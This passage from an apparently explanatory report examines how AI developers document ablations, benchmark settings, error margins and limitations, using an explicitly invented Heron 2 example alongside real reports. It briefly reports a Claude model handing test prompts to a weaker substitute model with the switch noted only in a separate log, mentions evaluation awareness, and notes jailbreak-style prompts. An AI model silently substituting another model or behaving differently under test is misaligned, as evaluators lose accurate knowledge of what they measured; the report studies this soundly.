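No human has yet checked the coding. The third model settled 33 of the 73 claims, including 7 of the 19 graded as controlled, so much of the result depends on one model's grading. Its decisions don't seem to have changed the overall result much. Of the 40 claims that both original coders graded identically, 12 (30%) had a controlled comparison, compared with 19 of all 73 (26%). The least reliable figure is the count of full data mixtures, where the coders' kappa was only 0.30.

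The quote check may make the results slightly too harsh. When a coder found a real ablation but garbled the quote, the script recorded it as no ablation. The script also checked only that a quote existed, so it would not have caught a misunderstood quote.

What counts as a novelty claim is also debatable. The coders recorded two untested claims in Mistral's report on its Mistral 7B model, presumably for its two main features, grouped-query attention and sliding-window attention, which both save memory or computation. But Mistral's researchers cited earlier papers for both, and Türkoğlu treats them elsewhere in the audit as adopted parts. If other reports contain similar cases, the true number of untested novelty claims is below 34.

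Evidence for a new feature can also appear outside a model's release report. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use a design called LatentMoE, which compresses each token's data before sending it to the experts. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares it with a standard mixture of experts on several groups of benchmarks. The compression is fourfold, and NVIDIA's researchers used the savings to increase the number of experts from 128 to 512. LatentMoE scored higher on every group. The later report on one of these models, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), explains the design and cites a separate LatentMoE paper for further details. An audit limited to release reports, with papers about a single component excluded, could miss the best evidence for a design like this.

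Other limits probably make the field look better than it is. The sample excluded the 80 architectures without a linked paper, which are the least documented. It also excluded closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, whose developers rarely disclose the architecture, so outsiders have few specific claims to examine.

The audit measures the evidence in the reports, not the quality of the models. An untested claim may still be true, and a company may have run the ablation without reporting it. But many changes to the Transformer failed when Narang and colleagues and the Tencent team retested them, so a feature's presence in a successful model is weak evidence that it helped.

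### Reports with better evidence

Türkoğlu's example of good practice is OLMo 2, also from the Allen Institute, although its report was not among the 40 sampled. Unlike Meta's widely copied Llama design, the model applies normalization, a rescaling step, to the output of each sub-layer instead of the input, and adds another normalization, QK-norm, inside the attention mechanism. The OLMo 2 team cited the source of each architectural change and showed its effect in a figure.

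Alibaba's Qwen3 also uses QK-norm. Its developers credited the same kind of earlier work and said they wanted stable training. A citation only shows where a part came from, and readers also need to know what it adds to the new model. In the library's code, the change from Llama to Qwen3 takes two added lines and two altered ones, apart from a switch that is off by default. Those four lines can matter a great deal in training, and they are easy to remove for an ablation if the company can afford the extra run.

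Large companies can do this too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a November 2026 report from the Russian company Yandex, describes training four versions of a model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first combined the existing Qwen3-Next architecture with a data mixture based on that of an earlier Yandex model. The researchers then added their new data, architectural changes and new training settings in turn, keeping the earlier changes each time. Adding the architectural changes brought the largest gains in programming and reasoning.

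This is far more than most reports offer, and a reader can see roughly how much each group of changes contributed. But several architectural changes share one step, so a reader can't tell their effects apart. The researchers also measured the new architecture only on top of the new data, so its measured contribution may depend on that order, as it did for Heron's memory layer and data filter.

Some companies publish ablations that make their own scores look less impressive. Developers sometimes add instruction data, such as questions paired with answers, to the text used in a model's initial training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on the small model Index-1.9B from the Chinese video company Bilibili, includes an ablation that measures how much this inflates benchmark scores. The report also compares deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters.

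### Does a release report owe readers an ablation?

The companies' best defense is that a release report documents a product. A customer choosing between two models needs to know which one works better, and a comparison of finished models answers that. The customer has little reason to care whether the gain came from the architecture or the data. Türkoğlu accepts much of this and gives the first Llama as an example. Meta's researchers built it mostly from parts that other people had invented, and said so. It was valuable because people outside Meta could use a capable model, and 47 architectures in the Hugging Face library now use code from it.

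A team with a fixed computing budget may also understandably use it to build a better model rather than to run ablations. Türkoğlu suggests, without having measured it, that publicity adds to this pressure, since a named new component gives a company something to announce. Without peer review, nobody outside the company can object before publication. The standard formats for documenting models and datasets also don't call for developers to separate the new parts from the borrowed ones and test the new ones.

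There is no sign that companies disguise old ideas as new ones. The coding models proposed five cases in which a report might have given a known technique a new name, but the authors had not hidden where the technique came from in any of them. The search covered only components and the passages that the coders picked out, so it could have missed other cases.

The product defense is reasonable for a report that only describes a model, but not for one that says a new layer made the model better. That is a claim about cause, and researchers elsewhere may spend months building on it. Companies have tested such claims before. Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the Transformer, varied components such as the number of attention heads to see what each contributed. The 2019 BERT paper removed parts of the training objective one at a time. Those papers were about methods,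 and their models were tiny by today's standards, so it would be unfair to expect the same of every release, but a company that can't run such tests can still label its claim as untested.

The labeled claim is the accurate one, but Türkoğlu concedes that it looks weaker than a rival's unlabeled claim. A company that is honest about this may therefore be at a disadvantage.

### Seven rules, applied to Mistral 7B

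Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for release reports. The audit measured how often reports already do what the first five ask, while the last two rest on argument alone. Mistral's 2023 report on Mistral 7B shows how they work in practice:

| Rule | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| 1. Give a controlled comparison for each new part, or state that there is none | Not met: no with/without comparison for either main feature |
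| 2. Report more than one run, or state that there was only one | Not met: number of runs not given |
| 3. Rerun the comparators under one setup, and mark any copied scores | Met: Mistral reran every comparison model itself |
| 4. Let outsiders evaluate the model, and report any third-party results | Met: the report mentions an independent human evaluation |
| 5. Disclose the data mixture, token count and computation | Not met: none of the three |
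| 6. Separate new parts from adopted ones, with the origin and usual name of each adopted part | Not scored, but the report cites earlier work for both main features |
| 7. Describe the code changes from the most similar public model | Not scored; in the library's code, the difference from Llama is one attention mask |

OLMoE meets rules 1, 3 and 5 but misses 2 and 4, so a reader knows how the team built the model but not how stable the results are. No report in the sample met more than three of the five measured rules, and 24 of the 40 met none. The scoring was stricter than rule 1 itself because it gave no credit to reports that openly said nobody had run the comparison.

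Most of these rules take little effort to follow. A report can satisfy rule 2 with the words "single run" and rule 7 with a sentence or two. Rule 5 is the hardest for a company, since the data mixture is often what it most wants to keep from competitors. In that case, Türkoğlu wants the company to name what it is withholding. There is no evidence yet that the rules would improve reports, as the audit acknowledges.

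### Can AI find the missing ablations?

If companies don't volunteer ablations, readers could ask an AI model which ones are missing. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2026) tests how well this works with two tasks. In the author task, a model reads a research paper up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations. The answer key is the 230 ablations that the researchers ran across 83 papers. In the reviewer task, a model reads a complete conference submission and names two missing ablations. The answer key is the missing ablations that human reviewers identified in 350 submissions.

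GPT-5.4, the best model tested, found on average 52% of the ablations in the author task and 37% in the reviewer task. The reviewer task is closer to what a reader of a release report needs. Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at finding a sensible replacement for it. When they did suggest changes, they often just varied a setting. Ten doctoral students tried the author task on one paper each and did clearly better, scoring 0.66 on a combined measure of how many ablations they found and how many of their proposals were right, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

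These scores probably understate how useful the models are. A good suggestion counts as wrong if no reviewer made it, and human reviewers often disagree with one another. Abramovich and Chechik had no human baseline for the reviewer task, so nobody knows what a good score would be. A panel of three language models did the grading and agreed only moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.62). Companies have also released much stronger models since GPT-5.4.

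*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models to design ablations for a part that had already been chosen, which is easier than also choosing the part. It used 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Human experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and consistency with the original study. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, against 4.80 for designs by human experts. An automated judge gave the two almost the same scores, so it did not detect this difference. When an expert wrote up to 50 words of feedback on GPT-4o's failed designs, their average soundness rose from 2.0 to 4.6 on the second attempt.

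Unreliable judging is also a concern for newer results. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan all the experiments for 300 recent papers, and GPT-5.2 was both one of the models tested and the judge. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest on ablations, with 3.99 out of 5, and GPT-5.2 scored 3.60. Giving GPT-5.2 a search tool lowered its ablation score to 2.93. The models did worse at choosing suitable datasets, comparators and metrics, where none averaged above 3.

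*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder test, in which a model must notice that an ablation is incomplete in a misleading way. It is one of 82 tasks based on everyday research work. A fictional paper reports results for six of the eight possible combinations of three components, A, B and C, and its authors conclude that A is the main source of the gains. The two missing combinations include B but not A, and would show whether B does just as well without A. The model has to search 150 experiment logs, find the gap and judge whether the authors were cherry-picking. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.3% of all the tasks, but the published results give no separate score for this one. In another task, almost every system failed to notice that the data were fabricated, even though every result had the same final digits.

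Some researchers already use such tools on their own drafts. Google's Paper Assistant Tool looks for confounding factors, missing experiments and errors in proofs. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which authors could use it before submitting to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey, 31% said they had run new experiments because of its comments. Google ran this survey of its own tool, satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and the new experiments weren't necessarily ablations. About a third of the respondents did not rate the feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

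A company could run a tool like this on a release report before publishing it, and a skeptical reader could run it afterward. For a large model, though, the reader would only get a list of missing experiments, because doing those experiments requires the company's training data and an enormous amount of computation.

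## What has to be reported with a benchmark score?

An ablation can be expensive, but describing how the company ran a test takes only a few lines of text, and without them nobody can tell what a score means. For Heron 2's 71% on LedgerFix, the invented benchmark of 400 broken accounting programs, a full description might look like this:

| What to report | Heron 2's entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | heron-2-0914, with normal safeguards, through the public interface |
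| Benchmark version and subset | LedgerFix 1.2, all 400 programs |
| Harness | The company's own, version 3, with code published |
| Tools | Code editor and command line, no web search |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Attempts and selection rule | Three per program; the model picks one to submit without seeing the tests |
| Budget | 50,000 tokens and 30 minutes per program |
| Grader | Automatic tests, no AI judge |
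| Number of runs | Five, averaged |
| Error margin | Standard error of about 2 points |
| Failed or dropped items | Six programs timed out and count as failures |
| Source of each comparator | Osprey: its maker's figure, from a different harness. Plover: not tested |

None of this gives away how Heron works.

### How much can the settings change?

The harness probably matters most. Epoch AI found, for a newsletter article on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, that switching it changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, changed by up to 15. Rival models' scores in launch tables often differ by less than that. The effect is larger for weaker models, and both of these date from 2025, so it may have shrunk since.

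The choice of software matters less for a simple question-and-answer benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running it and found that they used three different prompts and three different temperatures (the temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). When Epoch ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that range could be due to chance, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same.

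Even the connection to the model can affect the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and the industry's standard one. Many companies host open-weight models, and Epoch AI's staff found that some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off early. In one case the effort setting never reached the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort. The staff counted technical errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which Epoch AI does not normally do, so hosting faults would affect an ordinary test by a careful outsider less.

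Tools can double a model's score on one benchmark and barely change it on another, so readers can't apply a standard correction for them. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 got 42.6% on Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, without tools and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the images. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, it got 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them.

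A higher effort setting usually improves a model's score, but not always. On FrontierCode, a test of whether a model's code changes are good enough to accept, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it made more small unrequested changes, which the benchmark penalizes. Turn limits can also distort a comparison. OpenAI lists its older GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on an internal test of attacking browser software, against 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The company explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol got 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Using the higher score reduces Astra's lead from a factor of about seven to between three and four.

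It may be unclear which model produced a benchmark score. When Claude Fable 5 passed outsiders' test prompts to a weaker model, Anthropic's coding software recorded the switch in a separate log entry, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A tester who missed that entry would have attributed the weaker model's answers to Fable 5. In one of Anthropic's own experiments with teams of agents, a substitute model handled at least one turn in 72% of the episodes, though under 1% of all turns. Anthropic discloses this and warns against reading those scores as absolute measures of performance.

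A human or an AI model has to grade free-form benchmark answers, and an AI grader's errors can be hard to notice. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that decides whether a client would accept a piece of work. The center tuned the judge on four older models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human one, about 3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the work of the newer GPT-5.5, where human graders accepted 6.25%. It also accepted far too much of Claude Opus 4.8's work. A company could therefore check its judge carefully on existing models, use it on the next one and report progress that is mostly grading error.

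Finally, a report has to say how it treated questions that produced no answer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its 2025 models because of trouble with its infrastructure. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23. On Toolathlon, a test of office work with many tools, Anthropic's scores for two older Claude models are about three points above those on the public leaderboard. Anthropic attributes the gap to runs in which the benchmark's software produced nothing, which the leaderboard counts as failures.

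Dropping faulty questions is reasonable if the developer picks them before seeing the model's answers. Anthropic left 16 of 1,251 problems out of a legal benchmark because of defects in the data, and says it identified them before testing.

### How much of a score is luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so part of any score depends on which ones they happened to choose. For a test marked right or wrong, the standard error is

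√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond:

√(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 80% to 90%.

Suppose one model scores 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 points, and a rival scores 88%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for the rival's three-point lead runs from about −3.7 to 9.7. Because that interval includes zero, we can't conclude that the rival is better. With these scores, the test would need about 1,000 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

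Heron 2 leads Osprey by 71% to 66% on 400 programs. The standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 11.4 points. Because the interval includes zero, the lead may well be due to chance.

There is a better method when both models have answered the same questions. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). A hard question is usually hard for both models, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out when the developer compares them question by question. Suppose the results for models A and B look like this:

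| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 162 | 6 |
| **A wrong** | 12 | 18 |

A has 168 right answers out of 198 (85%) and B has 174 (88%). The 162 questions that both got right and the 18 that both got wrong say nothing about which model is better. Only the 18 disagreements matter, and the standard error of the difference is roughly their square root divided by the number of questions:

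√18/198 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The margin has shrunk by more than a third with no extra questions, but the interval, from about −1 to 7 points, still includes zero. If B had instead correctly answered every question that A did, plus six more, most researchers would count that as evidence of a real difference. Six disagreements that all favor one side are like six coin tosses that all land the same way, which happens once in 32 tries. The published scores would be 85% and 88% in both cases, so readers need the results for each question to tell the cases apart.

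Miller found that leading models' results on individual questions usually have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular benchmarks. (In the table above it is 0.62.) The gain in precision is therefore substantial, and it requires no data beyond both sets of answers, which a company doesn't have if it copied its rival's score from a web page.

Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a benchmark score only up to a point. Anthropic ran each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science ten times with Fable 5.1 and twelve times with Claude Opus 5, but the standard error was still 3.5 to 4.5 points. It stayed that high because a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks on either nearly every try or almost none. More tries at a task that a model always solves add no information, so only more tasks would narrow the margin much.

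On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has just 66 tasks, Anthropic gives a standard error of only 1.6 to 2 points. For Fable 5.1's 55.8%, the formula gives 1.6 points if each of the 990 trials counts as a separate question:

√(0.558 × 0.442/990) ≈ 0.016

The model attempted each task 15 times, and 15 attempts at one task are less informative than attempts at 15 different tasks. The published margin of error is probably about right for predicting a rerun of the same 66 tasks, but too small for predicting how the model would do on new ones. Readers can check this because Anthropic reported the numbers of tasks and trials.

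### One attempt or several?

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and the developer counts a success if any of five attempts works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the score becomes

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.92

A model with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly will score about 40% if it gets one try per question, and about 92% if it gets five independent tries and only one has to be correct. Researchers call these scores pass@1 and pass@5. The model is no better in the second case. Pass@5 is useful to someone who can recognize a correct answer, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, but it is of little use to a patient who has five different diagnoses and can't tell which is right.

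A developer has to report how many attempts a benchmark score allows, because a reader can't convert a one-attempt score into a several-attempt score, or the reverse. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 96%. Attempts aren't independent in practice, because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time.

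Anthropic reports three versions for Toolathlon, where each model had three tries at 108 tasks:

| Model | Single attempt | Any of three right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

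Fable 5.1 comes last if one success is enough and shares first place if the model has to succeed every time. A business that wants to automate its invoices would probably care most about the last column. (Fable 5.1 was the only one of the five to run with its safety filters on, which cost it a few trials.)

Choosing the best setting afterward has the same effect, but milder. As a rule, OpenAI's launch table shows the highest score at any level of effort. If five levels were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2.5 points, the highest would on average be 2.9 points too high. The true effect is smaller because every level gets the same questions, so the scores share part of the error. It is also smaller if one level is clearly the best.

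### What do the companies' notes contain?

No company covers the whole list for every score, but several cover much of it. Meta's note for its first Muse Spark model is one of the more thorough. It gives the effort setting for every rival, names any AI model used to grade a test, and usually states the number of attempts, such as 15 per problem on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. For one benchmark it also lists the processor cores and memory available to the model. Google's note for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives the exact model name that a customer would use, states that scores don't use voting among several answers unless otherwise noted, and names the public leaderboard behind several rows. It is vaguer about repeated runs, giving "multiple trials for smaller benchmarks" as the general rule and a number for only some tests. Neither note discusses error margins.

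The notes also show that rows with the same name can come from different tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Meta used the 120 public puzzles and allowed two attempts. Google took its results from the benchmark organizers' leaderboard, and the organizers keep their puzzles partly private.

Anthropic reports its test conditions in a chapter of its system card. By default, a score is the average of five trials at maximum effort, and the card describes exceptions test by test. It also includes unflattering details, such as a warning that the model's training data may include some of the research summaries behind a math benchmark. OpenAI reports its conditions in footnotes to its launch post. It is candid about individual tests, but the general note under the table doesn't give the number of runs behind a score.

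Anthropic and OpenAI reported FrontierCode scores under different instructions. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced its unrequested changes, but published the score without that instruction, 63.6%. OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files, and published 64.5%. It disclosed the full wording and explained that the message resembles one in its coding product and that nobody had optimized it for the test. Both choices are defensible, but Astra's 0.9-point lead is over a model that was given no such advice, and readers can learn this only from the footnotes.

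Settings are also harder to find when a company spreads them over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card, refers readers to a separate page for its test methods and to the previous model's card for the architecture, training data and safety policies. By contrast, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an outside tester's results page, lists the temperature, output limit and effort setting on the same page as the scores, and gives an error margin for most of the scores.

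### Tables assembled from different tests

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the first days of September 2026. Marie (2026) compared the four launch tables in a newsletter article, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, and found that they combined scores from different sources, although they looked like head-to-head comparisons. The companies had tested their own models and taken many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards and one another's announcements.

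On DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie objects that the four companies got these scores under conditions that were partly undisclosed and sometimes different. Chance could also explain the order of the top three models, which scored within two points of each other. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about four points from the choice of tasks alone.

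Readers can sometimes tell from the numbers where a company got its scores. OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam repeats three of Anthropic's scores exactly. A single row can also mix sources. For Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 52.6%, which is Anthropic's own measurement, and the older Fable 5 at 21.4%, which comes from the public leaderboard. Anthropic measured Fable 5 at 24.7%, so the improvement is 31 percentage points in OpenAI's table and 28 in Anthropic's. The difference is within the noise, but a reader of OpenAI's table would assume that one tester had produced both scores.

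Marie's most striking example is AutomationBench, a test of office workflows from the software company Zapier. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7% in the same tables. Marie concluded that gaps this large must come from differences in the tests, such as the version, harness, budget or scoring, but did not establish which.

Chance can be ruled out, because scores usually vary by no more than 1% from run to run, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The same page suggests two better explanations. First, Zapier's official score, which Anthropic used, comes from a private set of tasks, and there are also 600 public tasks that Zapier has not hardened to the same degree. Second, the official score gives a model no credit for a task unless it meets every requirement, while an unofficial score gives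 partial credit.

Partial credit alone could produce a gap of this size. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the private tasks and counted the share of objectives that a model met without breaking any rules. Claude Fable 5 got 48.6%, compared with about 17% on Zapier's leaderboard. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the product page with the higher scores, labels the row only as "E2E business workflows," so its table doesn't show whether Meta counted partial credit or used the public tasks.

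Models can be compared within either row, and Opus 5 beats Sol in both, but comparing scores across the rows can mislead. Muse Spark 1.3 is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's row, and Opus 5 is behind Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's. Yet Muse Spark's 49.6% in Meta's table seems to put it far ahead of Fable 5.1, which has 31.4% in Anthropic's.

OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer with mouse and keyboard, has the same problem. Anthropic reports a partial-credit score of 75.4% for Opus 5, while OpenAI reports 70.2% and Meta reports 68.3%. Anthropic used the August version of the tasks with further corrections, some of which it had proposed to the benchmark's developers. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection, and said in a footnote that it did not adopt Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading. Marie found that Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement,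 which Google acknowledged.

Marie thinks it is fine to quote a published score for a rival's model, and that this can be better than testing the model in an unfamiliar setup. Marie objects to unequal treatment, such as when a company searches for the best settings for its new model, runs it at the highest effort in its newest harness, and then compares the result with an older or lower-effort score for a competitor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* lists the tests for which the company ran rivals' models itself because it could find no published or leaderboard score. Whether a company quotes a score or runs the test itself, it can put the source next to each number.

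A chart can exaggerate the difference between two scores even when both are well sourced. If the bars for Heron's 71% and Osprey's 66% start at 60% instead of zero, Heron's bar is almost twice as tall. Anthropic uses shortened axes in a system card chart of measures of the model's apparent welfare, and warns in the caption that they magnify the differences. A chart can also leave out the error margin. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1,853 to 1,824 on an independent rating of professional work, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which ran the test, adds that the two confidence intervals overlap.

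### What 100,000 published results leave out

The notes of a few large companies are probably better than average. Reuel and colleagues, whose count of single-source scores came up earlier, examined the wider record in the *Evaluation Cards* study of 2026. They first reviewed 52 papers on how to report evaluations and interviewed people who run or rely on them. Then they built a public tool that collects results from many sources, works out which names refer to the same model or benchmark, and attaches four signals to the scores. For Heron, the signals would work like this:

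| Signal | What the tool checks | Heron's result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record include the temperature and output limit and, for agents, the harness, test plan and limits? | A warning, with a list of the missing settings |
| Completeness | How many of 28 items about the benchmark and its results have an entry? | A score from 0 to 1 for LedgerFix |
| Provenance | Did the developer, an outsider or both report the score, and what known risks does the benchmark carry? | "Developer only" |
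| Comparability | If there are two or more reports of the same measure, do they differ by more than 5%? | None until somebody else reports a score |

The tool doesn't grade companies. It also can't show whether a benchmark is good, since a developer could fill in all 28 items for a badly designed one. A score whose record passes the first check may still be hard to reproduce, because the list of settings omits the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

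Reuel and colleagues examined a collection that covers 635 benchmarks and 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the output limit from 95.6%. Half of the benchmarks had documentation for 10.7% or less of the items that the researchers looked for.

The tool had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. This probably overstates the difference, because a database that draws on leaderboards and standard testing software can easily miss a sentence in a PDF. Google and Anthropic both state in their documents that they used default sampling settings unless otherwise noted. Still, someone comparing scores in bulk would also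 have difficulty finding these settings.

Few scores have a second source, but the researchers found 181 cases in which different organizations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This is worrying, but the cases are few and are not a random sample. The 5% threshold is also the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error. By chance alone, two single runs of a model that scores about 85% on a 198-question test could differ by more than five points up to one time in six, and more often on smaller tests. Some of the 94 disagreements are therefore likely to be noise, though probably not most.

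The gaps are worst for agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), where the harness has the largest effect. No agent result in the collection included the test plan or the limits on the run. Agent benchmarks also had the highest share of results that came only from the model's developer, 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

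## Which limitations should a company disclose, and which does it disclose?

A company can list every setting behind a score and still mislead readers who don't know where the score stops applying. It therefore also needs to disclose limitations, and these come in three kinds:

| Limitation of | What it means | Example for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tasks or conditions in which the model fails | It often fails to repair programs that handle several currencies |
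| The test | Failures or abilities that the test cannot detect | LedgerFix doesn't check whether a repair opens a security hole |
| The inference | Conclusions that the result does not support | 71% on isolated programs doesn't show that accountants would save time |

These problems need different remedies. Heron's developer might need months of training to fix the currency problem and a new set of checks to find the security holes. It can correct the inference just by editing the overstated sentence.

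### From boilerplate to a useful warning

Suppose the report on Heron 2 contains this sentence: "Heron 2 can make mistakes, and benchmark results may not reflect real-world performance." That is true of every model on sale, so it won't change anyone's decision. The developer has the results for all 400 programs and could write this instead:

"Heron 2 repaired 24 of the 60 programs that handle more than one currency (40%) and 260 of the other 340 (76%), so its overall score of 71% is too high an estimate for businesses that trade abroad."

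This version names the condition, the size of the effect and the conclusion it weakens. The gap of 36 points has a standard error of about 7, so it is very unlikely to be luck. (If the developer searched dozens of subgroups before finding this one, it should say so.)

A company that knows about a problem but hasn't measured it can still state which way the problem pushes the result. Anthropic does this in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The experts who probed the model for dangerous biological help generally used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgment than the released one. The released model may therefore be more capable than the experts found. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel biological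 and chemical weapons, but it doesn't estimate how large the problem is.

### Why the warning belongs beside the claim

People copy scores from launch tables into articles, slides and rival companies' tables, but they rarely copy the appendix. If a limitation changes how to read a score, the company should disclose it next to that score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a good example of a disclosed limitation. One table shows that Astra refused more often than two older models when attackers designed prompts to get around the models' training. OpenAI explains beside the table that the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models' lower scores are expected. Without that explanation, the table would look like a fair comparison. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes Astra's result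 more convincing.

Anyone who read only the summary of the risk chapter in Anthropic's card would have the wrong idea of what the company tested. The summary states that all the evaluations in the chapter ran on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later Anthropic explains that several of the biology scores come from the earlier version without safeguards.

Companies sometimes add warnings after publication. OpenAI published its card on September 3 and expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests on September 9, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI lists these changes with their dates at the top of the card, which is good practice, but many people will have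 read only the first version.

An appendix is still the right place for long lists of settings. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) names accessibility as one of three central problems in evaluation reporting, along with reproducibility and accountability, and proposes a concise standard summary. Headings can also make limitations easier to find. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models has a limitations section in which each heading states a specific worry, such as "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" (evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested). Readers can therefore learn what might be wrong with the argument from the contents page alone.

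### What academic researchers have to disclose

In a 2019 paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the "model card", a short document that would give a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people and under different conditions, and any caveats. Companies took the term from that paper.

Conferences then began to ask for similar information. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and later a broader one, which has authors state whether they discuss the limitations of their work. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to penalize authors for being honest about limitations. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) made a limitations section compulsory at its main conference. The section doesn't count toward the page limit, so authors save no space by leaving it out, and the organizers can reject a paper without review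 if it is missing.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, social science and health research agreed on its 32 items. The last item asks for contexts in which authors do not expect their findings to hold. This is harder to answer with boilerplate than a general request for limitations, because authors have to name a context where their own claim fails, and they are the people most likely to know of one. The *REFORMS checklist template* lets authors put items in an appendix or explain why they left one blank.

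These norms work partly because a conference can reject a paper that ignores them. A model report faces no such check unless a law requires the disclosure.

### STREAM, a standard for dangerous-capability tests

The closest equivalent for company documents covers one of the most serious risks, that a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a model report should contain about each benchmark of this kind. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six categories:

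| Category | Criteria | An example of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
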